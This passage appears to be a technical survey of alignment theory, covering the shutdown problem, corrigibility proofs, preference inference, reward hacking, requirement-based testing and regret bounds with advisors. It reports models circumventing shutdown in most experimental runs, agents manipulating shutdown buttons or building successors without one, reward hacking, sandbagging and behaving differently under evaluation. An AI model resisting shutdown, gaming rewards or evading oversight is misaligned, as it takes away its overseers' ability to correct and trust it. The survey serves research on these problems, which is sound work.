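This would do no harm if the agent had no preference either way. Thornley's second theorem shows that this is rarely possible when preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. He imagines an agent that finds between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in lives of equal length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 in a long life to 3 in a short one. For each short life, the agent can therefore be indifferent to at most one long life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible comparisons between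 a short life and a long one.

The third theorem covers cases where an agent must give something up to interfere with the button. An agent patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts at the next step to finding 50 now will give up the 50 to stay running and find the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more to interfere with the button, but impatient agents are not very useful.

Developers can therefore be sure that an agent won't manipulate its shutdown button only if they are sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. They could train it to dislike manipulating the button, but Thornley doubts that they could tell whether it had learned a general aversion or only aversions to specific kinds of manipulation, or whether the aversion would hold when manipulation offered a large enough gain.

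Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead drops completeness. His agent has preferences only between lives of the same length. It prefers a short life with 4 facts to a short life with 3, and likewise for long lives, but has no preference between any short life and any long one. If one of the two lives gained a fact, an indifferent agent would come to prefer it, but this agent would still have no preference. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It then has no reason to give up anything to change when it shuts down.

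### Objections to incomplete preferences

Others might be able to exploit such an agent. Suppose it prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with something it likes less than the A+ it started with. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that Thornley's agents would play strictly dominated strategies, meaning plans that are sure to turn out worse than some available alternative. Sami Petersen rejects this claim in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* and defends the agents with several theorems. The agent in the example can protect itself by remembering that it gave up A+ and refusing anything worse.

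The objection about lost performance is harder to answer. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used Thornley's proposal to train agents in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and can delay shutdown by stepping on a button. The agents learned to randomise between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they got. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an ordinary agent would take the long run and collect more. If the short run offers one coin and the long run a thousand, a fully neutral agent still takes the short run half the time. Some loss is unavoidable, since Thornley wants to avoid agents that will do anything for extra coins. But the neutral agent also gives up coins when nobody would mind the delay.

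Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems show shutdown to be difficult where it matters most, when an agent is about to cause a catastrophe and people ask it to stop. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is similarly evidence that continuing would be bad, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying and disobeying. Thornley's model does not include requests of any kind.

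This reply assumes, as the off-switch game does, that the agent cares about what people want. Thornley's theorems are most worrying if it does not, and only experiments can show whether a trained model does. Thorstad describes an experiment in which three of the most capable models of 2025 were working through a list of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would trigger their shutdown. They got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent or less for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. Much of the behaviour therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions, though none of these tests involved serious harm. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any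 record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, which should provide more varied evidence.

### Nayebi's ranked values

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, returned to all five requirements from 2015. He defines an agent as corrigible if it meets four conditions in every round before shutdown:

- **C1:** If either the agent or the person chooses "off", the agent shuts down for good.
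- **C2:** The agent never disables, hides or presses the switch, and none of its moves increases the expected loss of human control beyond what doing nothing would cause.
- **C3:** Every subagent it creates satisfies C1, C2 and C3 in all later rounds.
- **C4:** Subject to these conditions, it maximises its task utility.

Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of scores for waiting for approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the safety scores. Suppose task scores lie between −1 and 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. An agent that acts without asking gets at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, even if it is truthful, causes no side effects and does the task perfectly. An agent that asks first gets at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, does as much damage as possible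 and fails at the task. Asking first therefore always scores higher. Similar comparisons show that the agent also scores higher by being truthful and avoiding side effects, which proves the result for a single round.

The proof does not require the robot to be uncertain or the person to be rational. However, the resulting agent asks permission for everything it does, and the proof does not guarantee that people benefit. For example, if an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent does harm. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume a vigilant overseer, who switches the agent off whenever the available evidence suggests that this would be better.

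Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability that the agent, acting over many rounds with scores learned from data, ever acts without approval, lies or causes side effects. This proof takes stronger assumptions. The learned total score must be close to the true one in every possible history, whereas developers usually measure average error. The agent must also care little about the future, or it might break a rule now to score better later. Nayebi calculates that choosing suitable weights is enough only if a reward one round away counts for less than a third of a reward now, which means a reward five rounds away counts for less than half a percent. For more patient agents, he suggests capping the rewards. The limit also loosens quickly as rounds are added. Over ten rounds at that rate of discounting, it multiplies the error by more than 29,000. Thornley found that patience makes agents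 both useful and hard to shut down, and Nayebi's guarantee is weakest for patient agents.

Soares and colleagues had earlier objected to designs of this sort that if an agent has reasons to deceive people but is penalized for deception, it will look for ways to influence them that the definition of deception misses. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Nayebi's theorem rules out such loopholes by assuming that the scores are accurate everywhere. He regards making them accurate as ordinary machine learning, but that is the step where the bridging claim has to hold.

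### A successor without a button

An agent could stop when someone presses its button but have already built a successor that has no button. The 2015 requirements forbid building such a successor, but the indifferent agent would build one if that saved any effort. The off-switch game has no move for building a successor. A robot that described its plan and waited would give the person a chance to refuse, but only if the person understood what the successor could do.

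An agent that builds a successor may well satisfy Thornley's formal definition, because it shuts down on command and building the successor need not change the probability that anyone presses the button. Thornley mentions that an agent could defeat the button by creating versions of itself that ignore it, but he notes that corrigibility covers new subagents and his definition does not. Having no preference about its own lifespan may not stop the agent from building one, because for any given lifespan it could still prefer that a successor carry on its work afterwards.

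Defenders can reply that copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that such an agent would not spend resources to build a different kind of successor in secret. One hope is that an agent would build its successor openly, because it plans for the case in which people leave the successor alone. A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* objects that this means training an AI to care about very unlikely hypotheticals, and that anyone who could do that would have simpler ways to make AI safe.

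Nayebi's definition explicitly excludes the successor, but his proof assumes that creating a subagent copies the parent's values, and does not show that the agent would choose to build an obedient one. If an attacker can alter those values, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the rules. Nayebi proves this by describing an agent that misbehaves exactly when a given program halts, so that a perfect checker would solve Turing's halting problem. Checking a limited number of steps is still feasible. The construction in *Corrigibility Transformation* also needs an extension to cover new agents. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, finds that his safety layer gives agents a reason to protect its key parts, but his proof that the layer works covers only what he calls "non-hostile universes".

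These papers address different questions. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that would make an agent accept correction even if it lacked the right goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent that already serves a person should let that person overrule it. Thornley identified which features of an agent's preferences lead it to interfere with its shutdown button, and Nayebi showed which rewards would suffice if developers could measure them accurately. Each question can have a definite answer that doesn't answer the others.

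The original question was never fully well-posed, because the requirement to build only obedient successors conflicts with the requirement to maximise Uₙ otherwise. Soares and colleagues noticed this conflict and asked how much time and effort an agent should spend on keeping its successors obedient. They warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Nayebi later answered their question by putting safety strictly first.

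## Learning and optimising a stand-in for what people want

The off-switch game requires a robot that can learn what a person wants, and Nayebi's guarantee requires scores that measure it accurately. Developers can infer what people want from their behaviour, or they can choose a proxy and optimise that. Researchers have made the doubts about these methods precise by asking whether behaviour determines a person's reward function and whether a proxy is safe to optimise. The answer to both questions is no in general, and the proofs are short. It is harder to decide what these results mean for real systems.

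### Reading preferences off behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that someone's recorded behaviour would maximise. It usually assumes that people act optimally apart from random mistakes. Real people also make systematic ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without assuming anything about how rational the person is.

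Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and confusions, and the person follows the policy π = p(R). The observer sees only π and wants to know R. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Even then, any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π fits the evidence.

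Suppose Dana can have coffee or tea each morning and always takes coffee. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Dana takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | coffee |
| Anti-rational: takes the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | coffee |
| Indifferent: takes coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | coffee |

A robot that makes Dana's breakfast should bring coffee if she is rational and tea if she is anti-rational. If she is indifferent, either drink is fine. Watching more breakfasts won't help the robot work out which is true, because all three explanations predict that she will choose coffee every time.

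The general theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how bad the consequences could be. Whatever a robot does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. If each of two drinks can be worth anything from −1 to 1, the worst mistake is to bring a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. A robot that chooses by tossing a coin still has an average regret of 1 in that case.

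The previously known ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and watching an optimal agent in enough different environments resolves most other ambiguities. But an anti-rational planner with reward −R behaves the same as a rational planner with reward R in every environment.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

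Any set of data has endless explanations that seem silly, such as the anti-rational Dana, and scientists usually rule them out by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this remedy using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

Adding one instruction, "apply p to R", to a program for a pair (p, R) gives a program for π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. The indifferent pair is hardly more complex than π, since it consists of a program for π and a line that discards the reward. Another useless pair has a planner that maximises immediate reward and a reward function that gives 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else. Both pairs are within a few instructions of the simplest possible explanation, but neither reveals anything about what the person wants.

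The anti-rational account causes a separate problem. Two minus signs turn any pair (p, R) into its opposite, and a program that picks the smallest number in a list is no longer than one that picks the largest. So even if the correct account is among the candidates, simplicity gives no good reason to prefer it to one that reverses all the person's preferences. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not help. Someone would already have to know the right answer to design a programming language that makes it very short.

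Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the useless ones, so favouring simplicity would lead to the wrong choice. One of their reasons is the amount of detail a sensible account needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to quantify every quirk like this. They also point out that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even the same person can give different answers when asked twice.

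This part of the argument is weaker. It shows that a sensible account is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If brains contain something like goals and planning, the shortest program for the behaviour might well include them. A similar argument would also suggest that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the starting state of the universe, because someone could always write all of history into the "laws". This objection doesn't affect the result about minus signs, which doesn't depend on how complex the sensible account is.

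The theorem showed that more data on behaviour cannot supply all the information needed to infer preferences. It did not invalidate any working method, because nobody infers preferences without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing information "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they guess one another's wishes, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

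Looking inside the agent may supply some of what is missing. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one very unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he holds the better hand. The reward for her move under one motive is exactly the opposite of the reward under the other. If Alice were a program, its code would show whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided that the variables meant what their names suggested. That condition is a bridging claim about the inside of a mind, and it is hard to establish for a human brain or a neural network.

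### Assumptions that restore an answer

The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that the better an action is for them, the more likely they are to take it. This fits many datasets fairly well but fails when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. Under this assumption, a man who wants to quit smoking but buys cigarettes every day appears to want to smoke.

Another approach is to assume that the person is trying to help the machine learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the human's reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. A solution is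 a pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the most reward on average. The robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, so if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it learns to make coffee for them rather than to seek coffee for itself.

In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.52 and that the robot initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the human considered only her own move, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that θ was above 0.5, guess 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead made one of each, worth 1, and the robot took this to mean that she valued them about equally,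 it would make 50 of each, worth 50, so she would lose 0.04 on her own move and gain 3.2 on the robot's.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning does not allow for this, because it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such behaviour is not, in general, part of the best pair of policies. They also prove that finding the best pair reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, and that the robot only needs to track the current state and its probabilities for θ. This makes the problem far easier than most games with private information, though still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) considers a robot that helps to cook a meal without knowing which one the person wants. The paper adapts existing methods to make such games, which had been intractable,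 easier to solve.

The game is well-posed, and its theorems answer the questions they address. It avoids the earlier impossibility result by assuming that the human knows exactly what she wants and plays her part well, which excludes the anti-rational Dana. The bridging claim is that a real person is close enough to this human, and the earlier theorem shows that watching the person's behaviour can't settle whether that is true.

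### Recovering a world model when the goal is known

The situation is much better if the agent's goal is known and only its beliefs about the world are unknown. Suppose, adapting an example from Levine, that one treatment works only for patients who carry a certain gene and another only for patients who don't. An agent scores 1 for each cure and must choose a treatment knowing what fraction of patients carry the gene, but not whether a particular patient does. As experimenters raise the fraction of carriers from zero, the agent switches to the carriers' treatment at 25 percent. If that treatment cures a fraction a of carriers and the other cures a fraction b of non-carriers, the agent is acting as if 0.25a = 0.75b, so a = 3b, which means it treats the first treatment as three times as effective for carriers as the second is for non-carriers.

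That inference depends on knowing how the agent is scored. An agent that considered the treatments equally effective but cared three times as much about curing carriers would switch at the same point.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) turn this trick into a general theorem. They describe the environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable. An intervention alters one variable, say by fixing its value, or hides some information from the agent. Experimenters tell the agent which intervention applies, and it responds with a policy. Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ under every such intervention and every random mixture of them. Then, for almost all such decision problems, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model is exact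 when δ is zero, and for small δ its errors grow in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with a good approximate model can find policies with low regret.

The theorem requires a known utility function and a single decision that does not itself change the parts of the environment the utility depends on. That describes a system that classifies medical images better than one that moves things around. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that act over many steps. Their agent can pursue goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, and it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, its policy determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

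√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The algorithm gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways, and records which it attempts. For instance, the goal might be to try an action 100 times and reach a certain state either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the more likely option, so varying the threshold of 30 until its choice changes shows roughly how often the action works. For P = 0.5 and an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.14 when n is 51 and 0.014 when n is 5,001. An agent that optimises only for the next step need not have a world model, and the paper proves that its policy gives no information about these probabilities.

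In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The original theorem also assumes the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that assumption and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

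Richens and colleagues relate three problems, each of which starts from two of the following and finds the third: a goal, a world model and a policy. Planning finds the policy, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal, and their own theorem finds the world model. All three need some link between the agent's goal and its policy, and in their theorem that link is the bound on regret. Nobody can check that bound without knowing the goal, so the theorem doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's.

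In alignment, people usually most want to find out what the system's goal is. The theorems help more when developers set the tasks themselves and want to know what a capable system has learned about its environment, perhaps to check its plans. Even then, the system has to be trying to do the tasks well, because deliberate underperformance would make the procedure's results misleading. The theorems also show only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, not that the system stores or consults one.

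### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Developers who can't find out exactly what people want have to optimise something else. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game learned to go round in circles collecting "powerups" instead of finishing the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of what can go wrong. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward of policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its average total under another. Given an environment and a set of policies, the two reward functions are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

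J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true reward function are hackable if some change of policy increases the reward under one and decreases it under the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and improving the proxy can never reduce the true reward. This guarantee is attractive because it holds however training moves from one policy to the next.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house. Every clean room is truly worth 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom and gives nothing for the kitchen. Take three policies:

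| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic and the bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The proxy gives the same reward for cleaning the kitchen as for doing nothing, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. The pair is therefore unhackable, and Skalse and colleagues find that this remains true if the robot can clean any combination of the three rooms. If the proxy rewarded only the attic, the pair would be hackable, because the proxy would rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

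The pair of reward functions becomes hackable if the robot can act randomly. For example, it could clean the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.25 and otherwise do nothing, which earns 0.5 on average under both reward functions. The proxy ranks this above cleaning the kitchen (0.5 against 0), but cleaning the kitchen earns more true reward (1 against 0.5).

Changing the kitchen's proxy reward won't solve this unless the new value is exactly right. The true reward puts cleaning the kitchen halfway between doing nothing and cleaning two rooms. If the proxy puts it lower, some random mixture of those two policies falls between the proxy's position for the kitchen and the true one, so the two functions rank that mixture and cleaning the kitchen in opposite orders. If the proxy puts it higher, the same happens in reverse. Only putting the kitchen exactly halfway avoids every such conflict,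 and the proxy then ranks all the policies just as the true reward does.

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. When all stochastic policies are allowed, an unhackable pair must either rank every policy identically or include a reward function that gives every policy the same value. So an unhackable proxy is either as good as the true reward or uninformative. The same holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is useful but imperfect.

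This result doesn't settle whether developers can safely optimise a proxy, but it shows that they can't write a reward for a narrow task and rely on it never to conflict with people's broader values. Any safety has to come from somewhere else, such as limits on the available policies or on how hard the system optimises. However, nearly every proxy counts as hackable, so the definition of hackability can't distinguish good proxies from bad ones. It treats a disagreement over a trivial amount of reward the same as a catastrophe, and it includes policies that training would never find. For example, Skalse and colleagues observe that a dishwashing robot could in principle get a low proxy score and a high true one by solving climate change. That possibility alone makes its proxy hackable.

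They call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They describe an earlier experiment in which researchers built faulty proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to hacking in five. The theorem can't explain why optimising the other four proxies didn't lead to hacking. It also doesn't settle what happens with a neural network that has too few weights to represent every small change of policy, because the proof needs a set of policies that includes all the small variations on at least one of them.

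Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less demanding definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. It considers only proxies that are correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, for example a system's behaviour before further training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the cleaning example, suppose the reference policy is to pick one of the three policies at random, which earns a true reward of 1 on average. The policy that maximises the proxy earns 2, so the proxy is not hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions* proves that, under its own assumptions, the rewards it corrects using feedback are not hackable in this sense. The weaker definition lets researchers prove useful positive results, but beating a poor reference policy is a modest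 achievement.

### Many requirements instead of one proxy

In *Alignment via Generalization* (October 2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua relax the question in a different way. They build on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of how many examples a system needs before its success on them is likely to carry over to new ones. That theory covers new examples of the same task, scored the same way. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask whether success also carries over to new requirements.

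They use "proxy" for a single requirement with three parts: a loss function ℓ that scores mistakes, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. A self-driving car might have one requirement about stopping at stop signs and another about avoiding hazards. A distribution T over requirements represents the whole of what people intend. The aim is to find a system h that minimises the probability of violating a requirement drawn at random from T:

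P( average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ ).

The threshold prevents a system from making up for a serious failure by doing slightly better at something routine. Suppose that one scene in 100,000 contains a hazard, and that model A's loss is 0.001 lower than model B's in ordinary scenes but 0.5 higher in hazardous ones. Averaged over all scenes, A gains about 0.001 and loses only 0.000005, so it has the lower average loss. If there is a separate requirement for hazardous scenes, A's advantage in ordinary ones doesn't help it meet that requirement.

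The strongest theorems in the paper concern testing. Suppose developers finish a system, then draw fresh requirements from T and fresh situations for each requirement. Losses lie between 0 and 1. If the system violates more than 1 percent of requirements by a margin of more than 0.1, then testing 600 requirements with 35 situations each, or 21,000 situations in total, is enough to catch it at least 95 percent of the time, however large or complicated the system is. The test protects against accepting a bad system, but it may reject a good one, since a system that only just meets a requirement can easily fail on a small sample.

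Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also define a "mis-alignment gap". They score each violation by the square of how far it exceeds the threshold. The gap is the average score over all of T minus the average over the requirements used in training. A large gap means training results make the system look better than it is. To estimate the gap to within ε, developers need a number of fresh requirements and situations proportional to 1/ε². Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

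Another theorem, about training, makes much stronger assumptions. Some system must exist that meets almost every requirement with room to spare. Developers must also have a learning procedure that comes close to the best possible average loss however they weight the training requirements. The method trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements that model handles badly, trains another model, and so on. The finished system picks one of these models at random each time someone uses it. With high probability, this mixture meets every training requirement on average, though individual models in it may not.

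With 1,000 requirements, a 5 percent chance of failure, and a learning procedure that exceeds the thresholds by 0.1 on weighted average, the theorem guarantees success after about 31,700 rounds, each of which involves training a model. In practice, fewer might be enough. The theorem shows that meeting many requirements at once reduces to a more familiar learning problem, but nobody would literally train a large language model this way.

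Neither theorem gives conditions under which training on some requirements will make a system meet others. Developers can use the testing theorem to detect that this has happened, and the training theorem covers only the requirements the system was trained on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's main open problem is how many training requirements are needed. This question has an easy answer if there are only finitely many candidate systems and developers can measure each system's losses exactly, but not for neural networks. The problem is only partly well-posed, because part of it is to find assumptions that would make a useful answer possible.

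The guarantees also depend on T. If nobody thought of a requirement, T gives it no weight, so a system can pass every test and still violate it. The test situations must also represent real use, and this assumption fails if a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but they warn that it might share the blind spots of the system being trained. Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition, theirs is loose enough to allow positive theorems about real systems, but using it requires defending the claim that a list of requirements, with a probability attached to each, adequately represents what people want.

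## Regret bounds as a criterion for alignment

Developers would run Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's tests on a finished system, but an agent that keeps learning while people use it can make mistakes that no later test will undo. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the small research group CORAL, wants a guarantee for the whole process, in which an agent learns how the world works and what its user wants while already acting on what it knows. She is looking for a theorem of the form "this algorithm achieves low regret with respect to the user's values in every environment of a broad class".

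Kosoy's most recent full statement of the programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), claims only that such a proof would replace a chain of informal steps, any of which might hide a mistake, with a list of assumptions that people could check. She compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

### Regret and traps

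A learner's regret over T steps is the expected total reward of the best policy for its environment minus the learner's own expected total reward. A regret bound is an upper limit on regret that holds in every environment in some class. Theorists usually want a bound that grows more slowly than T, because the average regret per step then shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret is at most 5√T, the average per step is at most 0.5 after a hundred steps and at most 0.005 after a million.

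Many algorithms achieve this for a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. They try every machine often enough to find the best one, and a bad pull costs only one coin. But trying everything is a poor policy if some mistakes are permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two environments. In the first, the agent earns 1 at every step as long as it takes action A, but if it ever takes action B, it earns 0 forever after. In the second, A and B are swapped.

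The agent cannot tell the two environments apart before its first action. If it chooses A first with probability p, its expected loss is about (1 − p)T in the first environment and about pT in the second. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so whatever the agent's algorithm or computing power, its average loss per step never falls below about a half in one of the environments.

Most theorists avoid the problem by assuming that no mistake is permanent or that someone periodically resets the agent. Others judge the agent only on what it does from its current state onwards. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent that has ruined everything gets a perfect score by this standard, because nothing it could do now would be better. Algorithms built for these weaker guarantees often explore at random, and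 Kosoy notes that they fall into every trap they come across.

Ordinary regret bounds can also be too strict when there are no traps. Suppose the only reward comes from unlocking a terminal with a secret password of 20 binary digits. The environment has a short description, and the agent can always start again, but it will need about half a million guesses on average. No algorithm can have regret that grows only modestly with the length of the description. Kosoy suggests treating the password as bad luck and requiring the agent to learn quickly only the part of the environment that has some structure. Making that distinction precise is still an open problem.

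### Asking an advisor

Kosoy deals with traps by letting the agent delegate a step to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. In the example above, the agent has two hypotheses, each covering both the environment and the advisor. Either A is safe and the advisor will take A, or B is safe and the advisor will take B. The agent delegates once, sees the advisor take A, drops the second hypothesis, and takes A by itself from then on.

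The general algorithm keeps a probability for each of a finite number of hypotheses and discards any whose probability falls below a threshold. At regular intervals, it picks one of the remaining hypotheses at random according to their probabilities and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor has some chance of taking the same action in the same state. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

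The proof requires that, in every state, the advisor never takes an action that lowers what can be achieved in the long run, and takes the best action with at least some small probability. An advisor who chooses at random among safe actions can meet both conditions, so the agent may become far more capable than the person advising it. The agent also needs little help. If it looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its average regret falls to a tenth, while the number of steps it has to delegate grows only about tenfold.

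People may not meet the first requirement, since they sometimes do irreversible damage by accident. The requirement also covers every state, including situations that the agent has brought about and no person has ever faced. It excludes any advisor whom the agent could talk into something ruinous. The second requirement fails if no person would think of the best action.

An agent with low regret can still carry some risk of catastrophe. Suppose the best policy earns 1 per step, and an agent has a 1 percent chance of ruining everything at the first step but otherwise behaves perfectly. Its average regret is only 0.01.

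Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) made different assumptions about the person in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They proved that, in general, an algorithm either constantly asks for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But an algorithm can succeed if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless.

That paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe. The 2025 paper builds on it to guarantee high reward as well, even in environments with infinitely many states, where the agent may never see the same state twice. Like the earlier paper, it assumes that advice carries over between similar situations. If a doctor has shown the agent what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same action should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. Before taking an action, the agent checks whether the mentor has demonstrated it in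 a similar enough situation, and asks for help if not.

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor rather than with the best possible policy. The mentor can therefore make mistakes, but the agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. The agent asks the mentor for help less and less often, though the decline may be slow. If n numbers describe a situation, the limit on questions over T steps is proportional to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps if n is 1, and more than 530,000 if n is 10. A realistic description of a hospital ward would need far more than ten numbers.

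### Worlds that fit no hypothesis

Kosoy's delegation theorem also assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, which learning theorists call realizability. An agent must be able to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be much simpler than the real world. This assumption is hardest to satisfy when the world contains other agents of similar ability. If Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, neither simulation ever finishes.

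*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related difficulty. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, so if Alice plays well, Bob may be facing an opponent he has ruled out. Theorists usually respond by asking only that a learner do nearly as well as the best member of some fixed set of strategies. For agents whose actions affect what happens next, this usually takes an infeasible amount of data.

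Kosoy's alternative is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), she says it borrows from imprecise probability, a theory used mostly by economists and decision theorists. A hypothesis can give a set of probability distributions over what will happen instead of just one. This set, called a credal set, is closed and contains every mixture of its members. The agent plans as if an imaginary adversary, nicknamed Murphy, will choose the worst distribution in the set.

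In the simplest version, an agent repeatedly chooses an action x, and a hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to each action. The value of an action is its average reward under the worst distribution in the set:

v(x) = min over P in h(x) of the average reward when P is the true distribution.

The value V of a hypothesis is the largest v(x) over all actions x. Regret over T rounds is T × V for the true hypothesis, minus the agent's expected total reward over those rounds.

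Suppose a courier program can take a ring road, which gets it there on time with probability 0.6, or a bridge controlled by another program that is too complicated to predict. The most the courier can ever learn about the bridge is that it gets the courier there on time with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, which may change from day to day. A planner that used the midpoint, 0.65, would choose the bridge, but an infra-Bayesian planner uses the worst case, 0.4, and takes the ring road.

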